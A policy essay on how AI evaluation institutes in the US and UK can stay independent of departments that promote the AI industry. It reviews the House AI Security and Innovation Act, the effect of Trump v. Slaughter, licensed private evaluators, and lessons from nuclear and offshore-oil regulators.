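Carson saw the renaming of the American institute as evidence that its "core mission" had enough support to outlast a change of president. This is plausible. Lutnick accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and an administration that believed this could easily have closed the institute, but it kept the testing agreements and the work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. A government that wants to help American companies has little reason to close an institute that exists to help them.

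Keeping such an institute open is valuable because a new government can rewrite a mandate quickly but may need years to recruit specialists, obtain security clearances for them and persuade companies to share unreleased models. An institute that accepts a worse mandate for four years might therefore do more good over ten years than one that insists on its original purpose and closes.

Nobody can know whether the American institute would have closed under its old name. Carson credits its survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public, which could also have protected an institute in another department. He also urged lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority, so he evidently did not think a friendlier name was enough. The House bill to establish the centre in law addresses part of that concern.

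In Britain, much of the institute's original work survived. Kyle's letter ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, but in it he also warned that serious risks might come "from the models themselves", a problem the institute still studies. He told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", a broad agenda that does not exempt British or American companies. But that instruction came from a minister, and a later minister could narrow it just as easily.

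The American record is more worrying. According to ABC News, by November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader, had lost some of its staff, and had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed. Members of Congress had been asking about the missing reports since August.

Work on methods continued. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that provides exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In November it released draft guidance on measuring uplift. This work looks rather like that of the old Bureau of Standards, which published plenty of useful technical advice and was wary of judging named products. It is useful, but it is less than the American institute was publishing before. The friendly framing may have preserved the office and much of its expertise,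 but not the work that could embarrass an American company.

### What the view predicts

If a department that promotes AI is a workable home, its institute should sometimes publish unfavorable findings about a leading domestic model, and should name the company and publish early enough for users to act. Such reports need not be frequent, and security may justify leaving out details. But if an institute has tested many domestic models over several years and has named only foreign models in its reports of failures, the view is hard to defend. A fair comparison would have to account for real differences between the models and check whether the institute applied the same tests and publication rules to domestic and foreign ones.

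The view also predicts that good technical staff will stay. The bureau's scientists threatened to leave in 1953 because they took Astin's dismissal as an insult to their work, and today's evaluators would probably react similarly if officials rewrote their findings. Departures are only rough evidence against the view, since people also leave for better pay or when a project ends. A group of resignations soon after a disputed report would be much stronger evidence, as would trouble finding a director whom the staff respect.

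Access should also keep growing, with more companies sharing their models earlier and more fully. Growing access alone would be weak evidence for the defenders, though, because the critics expect it too. They argue that companies have every reason to welcome an institute that never embarrasses them. The defenders' best evidence would be a company that gave the testers access to its next model even after receiving a damaging public report.

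## The case for changing the institutes' legal status or moving them

Critics and defenders of the institutes disagree about how a department that promotes the AI industry will affect an evaluator inside it. A third view is that legislators can redesign the arrangement. On this view, an institute's independence depends on who holds the five controls (agenda, methods, publication, appointments and staff, and money), and a new law or a new host can change who holds them.

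Reformers have five main designs. A legislature could protect the institute by statute and leave it in its department. A department could pay a private organisation to run a laboratory under a long contract. A government could set up an independent agency, move the institute to its security agencies or its leader's office, or license private organisations to test the models. The first two rows of the table follow specific American proposals.

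| Design | Agenda | Methods | Publication | Appointments and staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute for the existing institute | Director, within duties set by Congress | Director | Director may publish; companies must consent to release of their information | Commerce Secretary | Congress, through the department |
| Research centre under contract | Department sets the goals | Centre | Depends on the contract | Centre's operator | Department, through the contract |
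| Independent agency | Agency, within its statute | Agency | Agency | President or minister, perhaps with the legislature's consent | Legislature |
| Security agency or White House | Host | Technical staff | Host, with much of it secret | Host | Host's budget |
| Licensed private evaluators | Law or licensing body | Evaluator, under licensing rules | Shared between evaluator, company and licensing body | Evaluator | Company fees or a common fund |

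Each of these designs leaves some control with people who have an interest in the results, and several replace the growth department with someone who has a different interest.

### The House bill, clause by clause

The 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the US centre a statutory basis inside NIST for the first time. It would protect the centre's agenda fairly well but give its director almost no protection.

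The Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director and would only have to ensure that the person was qualified. The director would have no fixed term, the Senate would not vote on the appointment, and the Secretary would not need a reason to dismiss the director. In April 2026 a new director of the centre lost the job within days, ABC News reported, and the bill would not prevent that from happening again.

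The clause on duties does much more, because it obliges the director to evaluate frontier systems from American companies as well as from foreign adversaries. A centre that tested only Chinese models would be neglecting a legal duty. The director could add any other AI system that seemed relevant, and would draft the official definition of a frontier system, which sets the scope of the duty. The list of duties omits the centre's current job of resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation, although a Secretary could presumably still assign it. The centre would keep some promotional role, because it would have to "ensure continued leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation in the United States. Companies would still take part voluntarily, so any of them could obstruct the centre's evaluations by refusing.

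The director would choose the test methods but would have to consult AI developers before publishing standards or guidelines on testing, which gives industry one way to influence them. Consulting developers is sensible because they know their systems best, but the bill does not require the director to consult independent scientists as well.

The bill would require the director to publish standards, guidelines and best practices, as the centre still does. Under the bill, the director "may" also publish evaluations of particular systems, which the centre has stopped publishing, "as the Director determines appropriate". Giving this choice to the director rather than the Secretary helps, but a director whom the Secretary can dismiss at any time will not feel entirely free to use it.

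The confidentiality clause restricts publication further. Information that a company gives the director would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the director could release it only with the company's consent. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the activity it concerns. These protections should make companies more willing to share unreleased models, but the bill leaves unclear whether a test result counts as company information. Suppose the centre tests a model with its safeguards removed and finds that it breaks into a practice network in six runs out of ten. Although the centre produced that number, the company could argue that it describes a version supplied in confidence, so the centre needs the company's consent to publish it. Adding one sentence to exclude the centre's own measurements from the clause would resolve this dispute.

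The bill would let the director bypass the Secretary and send assessments, including unwelcome ones, straight to the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy, and to the White House science office. It also guarantees the director a place in any White House process on AI policy. These provisions help findings reach decision-makers, but not outside readers. The director gets no similar right to write to Congress. The Secretary would send Congress an annual report on the centre, covering its budget, its goals and any new AI capabilities that might affect national security.

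The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that such people could easily earn more in private firms and that the centre needed to attract them for "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026). Fifteen is few compared with the UK institute's more than 100 technical staff. The cap applies to the whole subsection on staff, so read literally it also covers employees on ordinary pay, though this is probably a drafting error.

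The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The $20 million is double what Congress appropriated for the centre for fiscal 2026, but less than the $28.0 million the administration has requested for 2027. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Roll Call reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supports a figure higher than $20 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed Obernolte's amendment.

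All of these protections would expire five years after enactment. This would give Congress a chance to correct mistakes, but as renewal approached, the centre would need support from Congress, the department and the industry, and its managers would be reluctant to publish a damaging report about a leading American company. The Secretary could study moving the centre, but only within the Commerce Department, and could decide not to do the study.

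Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, after adopting a substitute text whose changes it describes as conforming and technical. Members also added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI systems that carry out AI research. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics, lists no later action, so in early December the bill still appears to be waiting for a vote of the full House. If it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

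### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

An independent agency could fix the bill's weakest point, the director's job security. The usual American method is removal protection, a rule that lets the President dismiss an official only for a stated cause. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had this protection for decades. They served seven-year terms, and the President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The director of an AI evaluation agency with the same protection could publish findings that embarrass a company the President favours, and could challenge any dismissal in court.

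The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) largely prevents Congress from making an institute independent by protecting its leaders from dismissal by the President. In March 2025 Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. Roberts also doubted that independence produces neutral expertise, because agencies outside the President's control often become more obedient to Congress.

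The Court did not rule out removal protection for the heads of bodies that exercise no executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court counted regulating private parties, judging cases in-house and suing on the government's behalf as executive power. The US centre does none of these things. Congress could therefore argue that it may protect the director of a body that only tests models by agreement and reports its findings. The argument would be much weaker if Congress also let the body demand models from companies, because the body would then be enforcing the law against private parties. American reformers may have to choose between protecting the director and giving the body that power.

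The argument is untested even for a powerless evaluator. The 1935 decision concerned agencies with "no place in the executive department", and a centre inside the Commerce Department is plainly part of the executive branch. Congress could avoid that difficulty by putting the evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and does not answer to the President.

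The ruling also does not settle whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, from dismissal. A director appointed by the Commerce Secretary would probably be one. The Court has twice let Congress restrict the dismissal of certain officers appointed by department heads, but the Congressional Research Service warns that the reasoning in *Slaughter* may put those decisions in doubt. On the same day as *Slaughter*, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an institute founded in 2023 can hardly claim.

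Congress has more reliable tools that do not depend on job security. It can require the Senate to confirm the director, which might push the President towards a more respected candidate. It can put a commission in charge and require votes from both parties for any action, though the body might then act slowly or not at all. It can also prescribe procedures, such as requiring the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation within 90 days, except where publication would endanger security. That deadline would still apply if the President replaced the director. The Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies, and a rule for one agency would be a fairly small step beyond them.

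The best objection to an independent agency is that it may be too far from the people who make decisions. An official who has to decide this week whether hospitals may use a new model will ask advisers who work nearby. If the evaluator is in another building and limits its contact with officials, its report may arrive late or go to someone with no say in the decision. An evaluator that belonged to Congress would be even more distant. Ministers might then build a second testing team of their own, without the protections that keep the first one independent.

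### A statute for the British institute

Parliament faces no equivalent constitutional limit and can protect an official's job, but it has given the UK institute no such protection, and the institute still has no statute. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a coming AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which a department funds but does not run from day to day. The government has not introduced that bill. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

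British law already protects one small technical body from the department that funds it. The Treasury funds the Office for Budget Responsibility, whose official economic forecasts can embarrass it. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gives the Office complete discretion over how it does its work and a right to the government information it needs. The Chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee. A similar law could protect the AI institute's methods, publications and leadership while leaving it in its department.

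The comparison is weaker on access, because the forecasters need information from the government, whereas the AI institute needs models from private companies, several of them American. Parliament would have to decide whether to make access compulsory, which is much more contentious than protecting a director. A statute could also define the subject so precisely that the institute could not follow a technology that changes every few months.

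### A research centre under contract

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes instead that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation outside the civil service that does research for the government under a long-term contract. The best-known example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA.

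Pay is a large part of the appeal. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. A contract laboratory could recruit without the federal hiring rules, and according to the proposal, the freedom to publish would attract researchers whose employers keep their work secret. A small version would have dozens of staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example for the full version is the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

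Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists think such laboratories work best when the sponsor sets "the what" and leaves "the how" to the researchers. That would protect the methods and the staff, but the Commerce Department would still set the agenda and decide whether to renew the contract. Closer supervision of the Energy Department's laboratories has already led to complaints of micromanagement.

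The proposal combines testing with promotion. The laboratory would look for security risks in American and foreign models, and it would also support exports and trade negotiations. Researchers who found a serious flaw in an American product would be working for a laboratory with a contractual duty to help sell it. The US centre would oversee the laboratory, so both would have this conflict. A contract limited to testing, with a guaranteed right to publish, would avoid much of the conflict, but it would appeal less to a department that wants help with exports.

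It would also be slow. Recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up. The Commerce Department's existing one, for cybersecurity, began with a public notice in April 2013, and the non-profit MITRE won the contract to run it in September 2014. If the department announced an AI laboratory in December 2026, the laboratory would open in mid-2028 at that pace. The wait would be about as long as the time between Lutnick renaming the US centre and the announcement.

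### Moving to the security agencies or the White House

Moving an institute closer to the centre of power would solve the problem of distance. In October 2026, a White House official gave roughly that reason for moving three of the US centre's senior officials. Supporters told ABC News that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

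Security agencies can offer an evaluator staff with clearances and knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that testers need to judge a model's answers. Their operations also depend on accurate results. But they may be customers for the same models, and they sometimes have reasons to keep a weakness secret. If testers found a way around the safeguards of a widely used foreign model, for example, an intelligence agency might prefer to exploit it.

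Secrecy would also weaken the testing, because outside scientists could not see the methods to correct them. It would keep warnings from hospitals and foreign governments that could otherwise act on them. An institute could publish an open version of each report and keep a classified one, but the host would decide what went into the open version.

The move might not separate the centre from AI promotion either. In October 2026, Reuters reported, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the administration's AI czar, to coordinate federal efforts to maintain American leadership in the technology. The head of the intelligence agencies therefore also has the job of promoting AI. The House bill's direct line to the National Security Council would provide much of the benefit of a move without making the centre answer to the people who receive its findings.

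### Licensed private evaluators

The government could also license private organisations that it judges fit to do the testing. Kalkar and colleagues describe an independent verification organisation as a licensed, expert-led body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. The private evaluators that companies now invite have no such licence and work on terms the companies set.

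American states have moved faster than Congress. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn an official designation, though no company has to hire a designated organisation. Connecticut has launched a pilot with up to five organisations. Illinois has gone further. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly catastrophic-risk audits by auditors who are financially independent of them.

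Two federal proposals would make such checks compulsory for the largest developers. Under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, the US centre would license the organisations that do the checks, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain one, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing in late August for the committee to take up the bill in September.

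Compulsory assessment would end companies' power to refuse evaluators access, which the House bill for the US centre would leave intact. Kalkar and colleagues would also have an arbitration authority settle disputes over access. An evaluator who still lacked evidence could say so in the report, so a company would gain nothing by withholding it. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a public statement after every evaluation, giving the overall result, what the evaluator tested and the limits of the test. The company and the licensing body would see the full report. The public would learn less than from a full government evaluation, but more than from one that the centre decided not to publish.

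The obvious objection is evaluator capture, because companies that choose and pay their own evaluators can replace one that fails their models. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate those who pay from those who evaluate, through a common fund with its own administrator. The fund would also pay for a second evaluator to examine findings that a company disputed. This is a good answer to the fee problem, but it does not address the shortage of evaluators. Few people are qualified, many of them work for the companies, and many share professional networks and similar views about which risks matter.

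Companies can also influence the agenda by helping to write the law. Anthropic has proposed a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that thresholds like these push more common harms off the agenda. For the gravest risks, private evaluators may lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's advice on weapons would work, so a government institute would probably still have to do some of the testing.

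Both federal proposals would also involve the Commerce Department again, by having it issue the licences. Even if the department could not edit a report, it could decline to renew the licence of the organisation that wrote it. California gave the licensing job to its Government Operations Agency, which mainly manages the state's own administration and has much less to gain from a flattering result.

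## Nuclear power and offshore oil: what happened when promotion and oversight were split

Governments have several times taken safety regulation away from an organisation that also promoted the industry. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1974 and for offshore oil in 2010 and 2011, and Japan did it for nuclear power in 2012. In July 2026 the US government reversed part of the offshore split. The three cases are good evidence that promotion can weaken oversight, but much weaker evidence that separation repairs it.

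### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the spread of civilian nuclear power a national goal. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to persuade companies to build reactors and also ensure that those reactors were safe. Senator Clinton Anderson's staff considered splitting these jobs between separate agencies in the 1950s, according to the official history published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The staff advised against the split, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people.

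Anderson settled for three smaller reforms, which became law in 1957. They gave a committee of reactor safety advisers a permanent legal basis, made its reports on licensing cases public and required public hearings on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but toned down its objections because Anderson had attached the reforms to a bill it badly wanted, which insured reactor owners against the cost of an accident.

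AEC officials cared about safety, but the history describes them as believing that growth was the more immediate need, because Congress was pressing for reactors and private companies were hesitating to pay for them. A new reactor was visible progress, while a safety question was a matter of judgement that future research would probably settle. The AEC issued a construction permit for an experimental fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more fuel than it uses, despite the safety advisers' reservations.

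The AEC also withheld unfavorable safety findings. In 1964 and 1965, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated a 1957 study of the damage a severe reactor accident could do. Companies were by then planning much larger reactors, and the new estimates were far worse. The AEC did not release the work until 1973.

The AEC's handling of reactor cooling tests is the closest parallel to an AI institute getting an awkward result. By 1967 an AEC task force had concluded that if a large reactor lost its cooling water, the molten fuel might break out of the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on an emergency system to pump water into the core, and the AEC had very little experimental evidence that such systems worked. It was planning a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to the breeder reactor, which its chairman,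 Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal".

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break, then injected the emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict what would happen in an accident. They did not prove that the emergency systems would fail, because a real core was 144 inches long and the model differed from a power reactor in other ways too.

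The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress. The results came at an awkward time, when electricity companies were complaining about licensing delays and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The AEC decided to issue interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. In June 1971 its director of regulation, Harold Price, told reporters he was "confident" that the rules would ensure adequate cooling.

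News of the tests got out anyway, and critics demanded a halt to licensing. The AEC held public hearings between January 1972 and July 1973, hoping to settle the technical questions before they delayed individual plants. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists was one of its most persistent opponents at the hearings. The profile *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* describes him as an economics graduate in his twenties, not a scientist. But he could draw on dissent inside the AEC. Two of its regulatory specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, disagreed with the interim rules, and scientists at its national laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts. The AEC issued new requirements in December 1973.

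According to the official history, the AEC could have admitted that the tests mattered and taken time to study them. Instead, it hurried to protect public confidence, which gave weight to the charge that it was too keen on nuclear power to attend to safety. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving regulation to the NRC and development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration.

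In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC despite the split. The NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, and presumably many of their habits.

### Japan's nuclear agency

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

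In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company. According to the commission, NISA and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that the company had not prepared for this, but did not order it to act. The commission said the regulator knew less than the company and let it delay or soften new rules.

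NISA's failure at Fukushima was that it had a warning and did not insist on a response, whereas the AEC hid the result of a test it had run. The parent ministry's interest in nuclear power helps explain NISA's inaction, but so does the company's technical advantage over the agency, which moving NISA to another ministry would not remove.

By August 2011, without waiting for the commission, ministers had a plan to merge NISA with an advisory body and put the new agency in the Environment Ministry, according to Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017), a study of regulators that also have other jobs. The final design gave the regulator more independence than an ordinary bureau. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, is attached to the Environment Ministry, but the prime minister appoints its chair and four commissioners with parliament's consent. The law also restricts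 its staff from moving back to offices that promote nuclear power.

The new authority has shown that it can turn down a reactor owner. In November 2024 it rejected an application to restart the second reactor at Tsuruga because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the rules written after Fukushima. But the authority has also gone along with government policy. In February 2023 it approved a system that would let reactors run for more than 60 years. One of the five commissioners voted against it, objecting that the change was not based on any new scientific finding. The vote was public, so outsiders could see the disagreement and the reason for it.

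### The Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, partly because two agencies had shared the management of offshore oil and coordinated it badly. One of them, the US Geological Survey, also collected royalties, and its neglect of this work was costing the government several hundred million dollars a year. MMS took over leasing seabed to oil companies, regulating the safety of their drilling and collecting the government's share of the revenue.

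On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) called the disaster "entirely preventable" and blamed both BP, which had leased the rig, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which had failed to restrain BP.

Inspectors at a Minerals Management Service (MMS) office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from the companies they inspected. Some MMS scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled them when they warned of environmental risks. MMS began discussing safety management systems with the industry in 1991, but the resulting standards became compulsory only after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill.

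Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced within a month that the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" must be divided. A separate revenue office opened in October 2010. A year later the department finished splitting the rest of the agency into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

### Carrigan's case against blaming the structure

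Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, thinks this account of MMS puts too much weight on the agency's conflicting missions. He makes this argument at length in his Harvard dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), which he later developed into a book.

MMS does not seem to have put revenue first, although collecting it might have given the agency a reason to go easy on drillers, since more drilling eventually meant more royalties. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and the offshore staff mainly near the Gulf, with different skills and poorly connected computer systems. Before the spill, most of the criticism from Congress and government auditors concerned revenue collection, which should have been going well if it had been the priority. The offshore staff made that work harder by failing to pass on companies' production data.

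Critics also objected that Congress let MMS keep some of the rent from offshore leases to pay for its work. Carrigan replies that Congress fixed the amount in advance, so MMS could not raise its own budget by leasing more. The rent also came only from leases not yet producing oil, so an agency trying to protect that income would have been slow to approve drilling.

The 2008 scandal also supports his argument, because the MMS employees involved worked in the revenue division. Government investigators reported that they had taken gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The Lake Charles case supports the argument less clearly because it involved safety inspectors, but moving the leasing office to another agency would not have ended their personal ties to the industry. One employee there said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and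 that some had known the companies' staff all their lives.

Leasing and safety staff, by contrast, worked closely together, and Carrigan accepts that their goals could conflict. He argues that MMS would have resolved the conflict in favour of drilling because elected politicians wanted it to. From the mid-1990s, presidents and Congress pushed for more domestic oil, and the public increasingly agreed. The Clinton administration gave MMS awards for its cooperative style of regulation. A law passed in 2006 opened millions more acres of the Gulf to leasing. Shortly before the spill, President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills". Carrigan doubts that a regulator with a single purpose would have behaved very differently under this pressure.

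Carrigan's argument about revenue is persuasive, but his argument about leasing is less so. Political pressure can easily reach inspectors through an agency head who also has to lease more seabed. Carrigan concedes that a split could help if it shields officials from that pressure. He also doesn't claim that MMS was a good regulator. Recorded spills had been at historically low levels, but he points out that such a record can hide the danger of a rare, enormous spill.

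### Scores for 144 agencies

Famous failures are a poor sample because regulators with two jobs don't face inquiries when they perform well. Carrigan therefore compared 144 US federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every government programme between 2002 and 2008. He matched 1,062 programmes to the agencies that ran them and used only the part of each score that measured results. He averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to better-funded programmes.

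| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored 9.0 points lower on average than all the other agencies. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about two of every hundred samples. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for agencies' funding and political leanings, and also when he compared agencies within the same department.

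This supports the critics of dual mandates, but another result does not. Mixed agencies scored almost the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on their other programmes (48.2). If promotion usually crowded out safety, as the theory of competing goals predicts, the regulatory scores should have been clearly lower. The average could still include some agencies that neglected regulation and others that neglected their other programmes.

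Carrigan found in a survey of federal employees that confusion about goals partly explained why mixed agencies performed worse. In the average mixed agency, 29.1 per cent of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 31.9 per cent in agencies that only regulated and 32.3 per cent in those that did not regulate. Agencies whose staff were surer of the connection got better results, but mixed agencies still scored worse after he accounted for this.

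He suspects that coordination explains some of the rest. An agency with conflicting jobs can separate them internally, as MMS did with revenue and safety, but the staff doing each job then share less information. Splitting the agency in two may make this worse. According to Salazar's own plan for dividing MMS, the new leasing and safety bodies would need "close program coordination".

Carrigan's later paper, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes did worse largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. A department that courts investment from an AI company while its institute looks for dangers in the company's models is in a position close to this. An agency that issues grants and runs a laboratory also has two jobs, but they need not conflict in this way.

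These results are limited because the scores measured how far programmes met their stated goals, not how well they prevented accidents, and only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. The scoring was also political to some degree. A shift towards conservative leanings of roughly the difference between the Labor and Interior Departments was associated with an 11-point higher score from President George W. Bush's budget office. Carrigan controlled for this, but the effect was larger than the one he was trying to measure. Governments may also combine jobs because they are hard to separate, and such jobs might go badly however they are organised.

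### What became of the successors

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the offshore leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration on 10 July 2026, less than 15 years after they were separated. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, kept the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest. On Carrigan's evidence, the order kept the wrong office separate, because revenue work had done little to weaken safety regulation and leasing was the job most likely to conflict with it.

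One reason Burgum gave was that the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems and had trouble coordinating, much as Carrigan had predicted. The other was to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, the sort of political pressure that Carrigan blamed for MMS's behaviour. Burgum may be right that companies' operational failures, rather than the structure of MMS, mainly caused the 2010 disaster, but a safety regulator is supposed to catch such failures.

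Opinion on the merger is divided. The energy lawyer Jim Noe, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), attributed it to a long search for efficiency rather than pressure from the oil industry. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* objected that the independent commission on the spill had found dangerous conflicts of interest in the agency before it was split. Senior Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate two days before Burgum signed the order, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), on Rep. Jared Huffman's website.

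The safety rules written after 2010 remain in force. The new agency's director has nine months to settle its structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspections. It is too early to tell how much the merger will change, but it may change little if the director keeps inspectors and leasing staff under separate managers.

Congress created the NRC in 1974 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The NRC is still legally separate from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, but the President has pushed it towards promotion. In May 2025 Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The following month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of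 Reactor Regs* describes a proposed rewrite of the licensing and oversight rules as part of the NRC's response to an order to "refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development".

Some of the changes do not obviously affect safety. In July 2026 the NRC proposed leaving matters such as construction noise and dust out of its environmental reviews unless it has authority over them (Patel, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With National Environmental Policy Act*). The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy while arguing that soaring demand for electricity requires faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). A regulator can work faster without becoming careless, particularly if it was slow for bad reasons.

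Congress wants faster licensing too. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved six bills on nuclear regulation in September 2026. The bills would change the rules on mandatory hearings and independent technical review, safeguards like those Anderson secured in 1957. Finan, who studies energy policy at Columbia University, thinks the success of the reforms will depend on whether the NRC can become more efficient without weakening safety or losing public confidence.

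For half a century, the NRC has not had a parent department that promotes nuclear power, but a president still changed its priorities within about a year. Separation protects a regulator from a minister who promotes the industry, but much less from a head of government who wants the same thing.

### What carries over to AI institutes

Comparing accidents before and after a split can't easily show its effect, because governments usually reorganise after a disaster, when much else is changing too. After Deepwater Horizon, the Interior Department also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers, made safety management systems compulsory and expanded inspections. Companies had just seen how much the disaster cost BP. Any improvement after 2011 could have come from these changes rather than from the split.

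Large accidents are also so rare that 15 years without one is weak evidence that the split worked. The biggest American offshore spill before 2010 was off Santa Barbara in 1969, so suppose that such disasters happen at random about once every 40 years. If the split achieved nothing, the chance of 15 years without one is e^(−15/40), or about 69 per cent. If it halved the risk, which would be a great success, the chance is only slightly higher, at e^(−15/80), or about 83 per cent.

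The same caution applies to failures. Three Mile Island happened little more than four years after the AEC was abolished, but one accident is not enough to show that the split was useless. The AEC case avoids one common problem, because Congress acted after a loss of trust rather than a reactor disaster. There is still no way to know how the AEC would have behaved in the 1980s had it survived.

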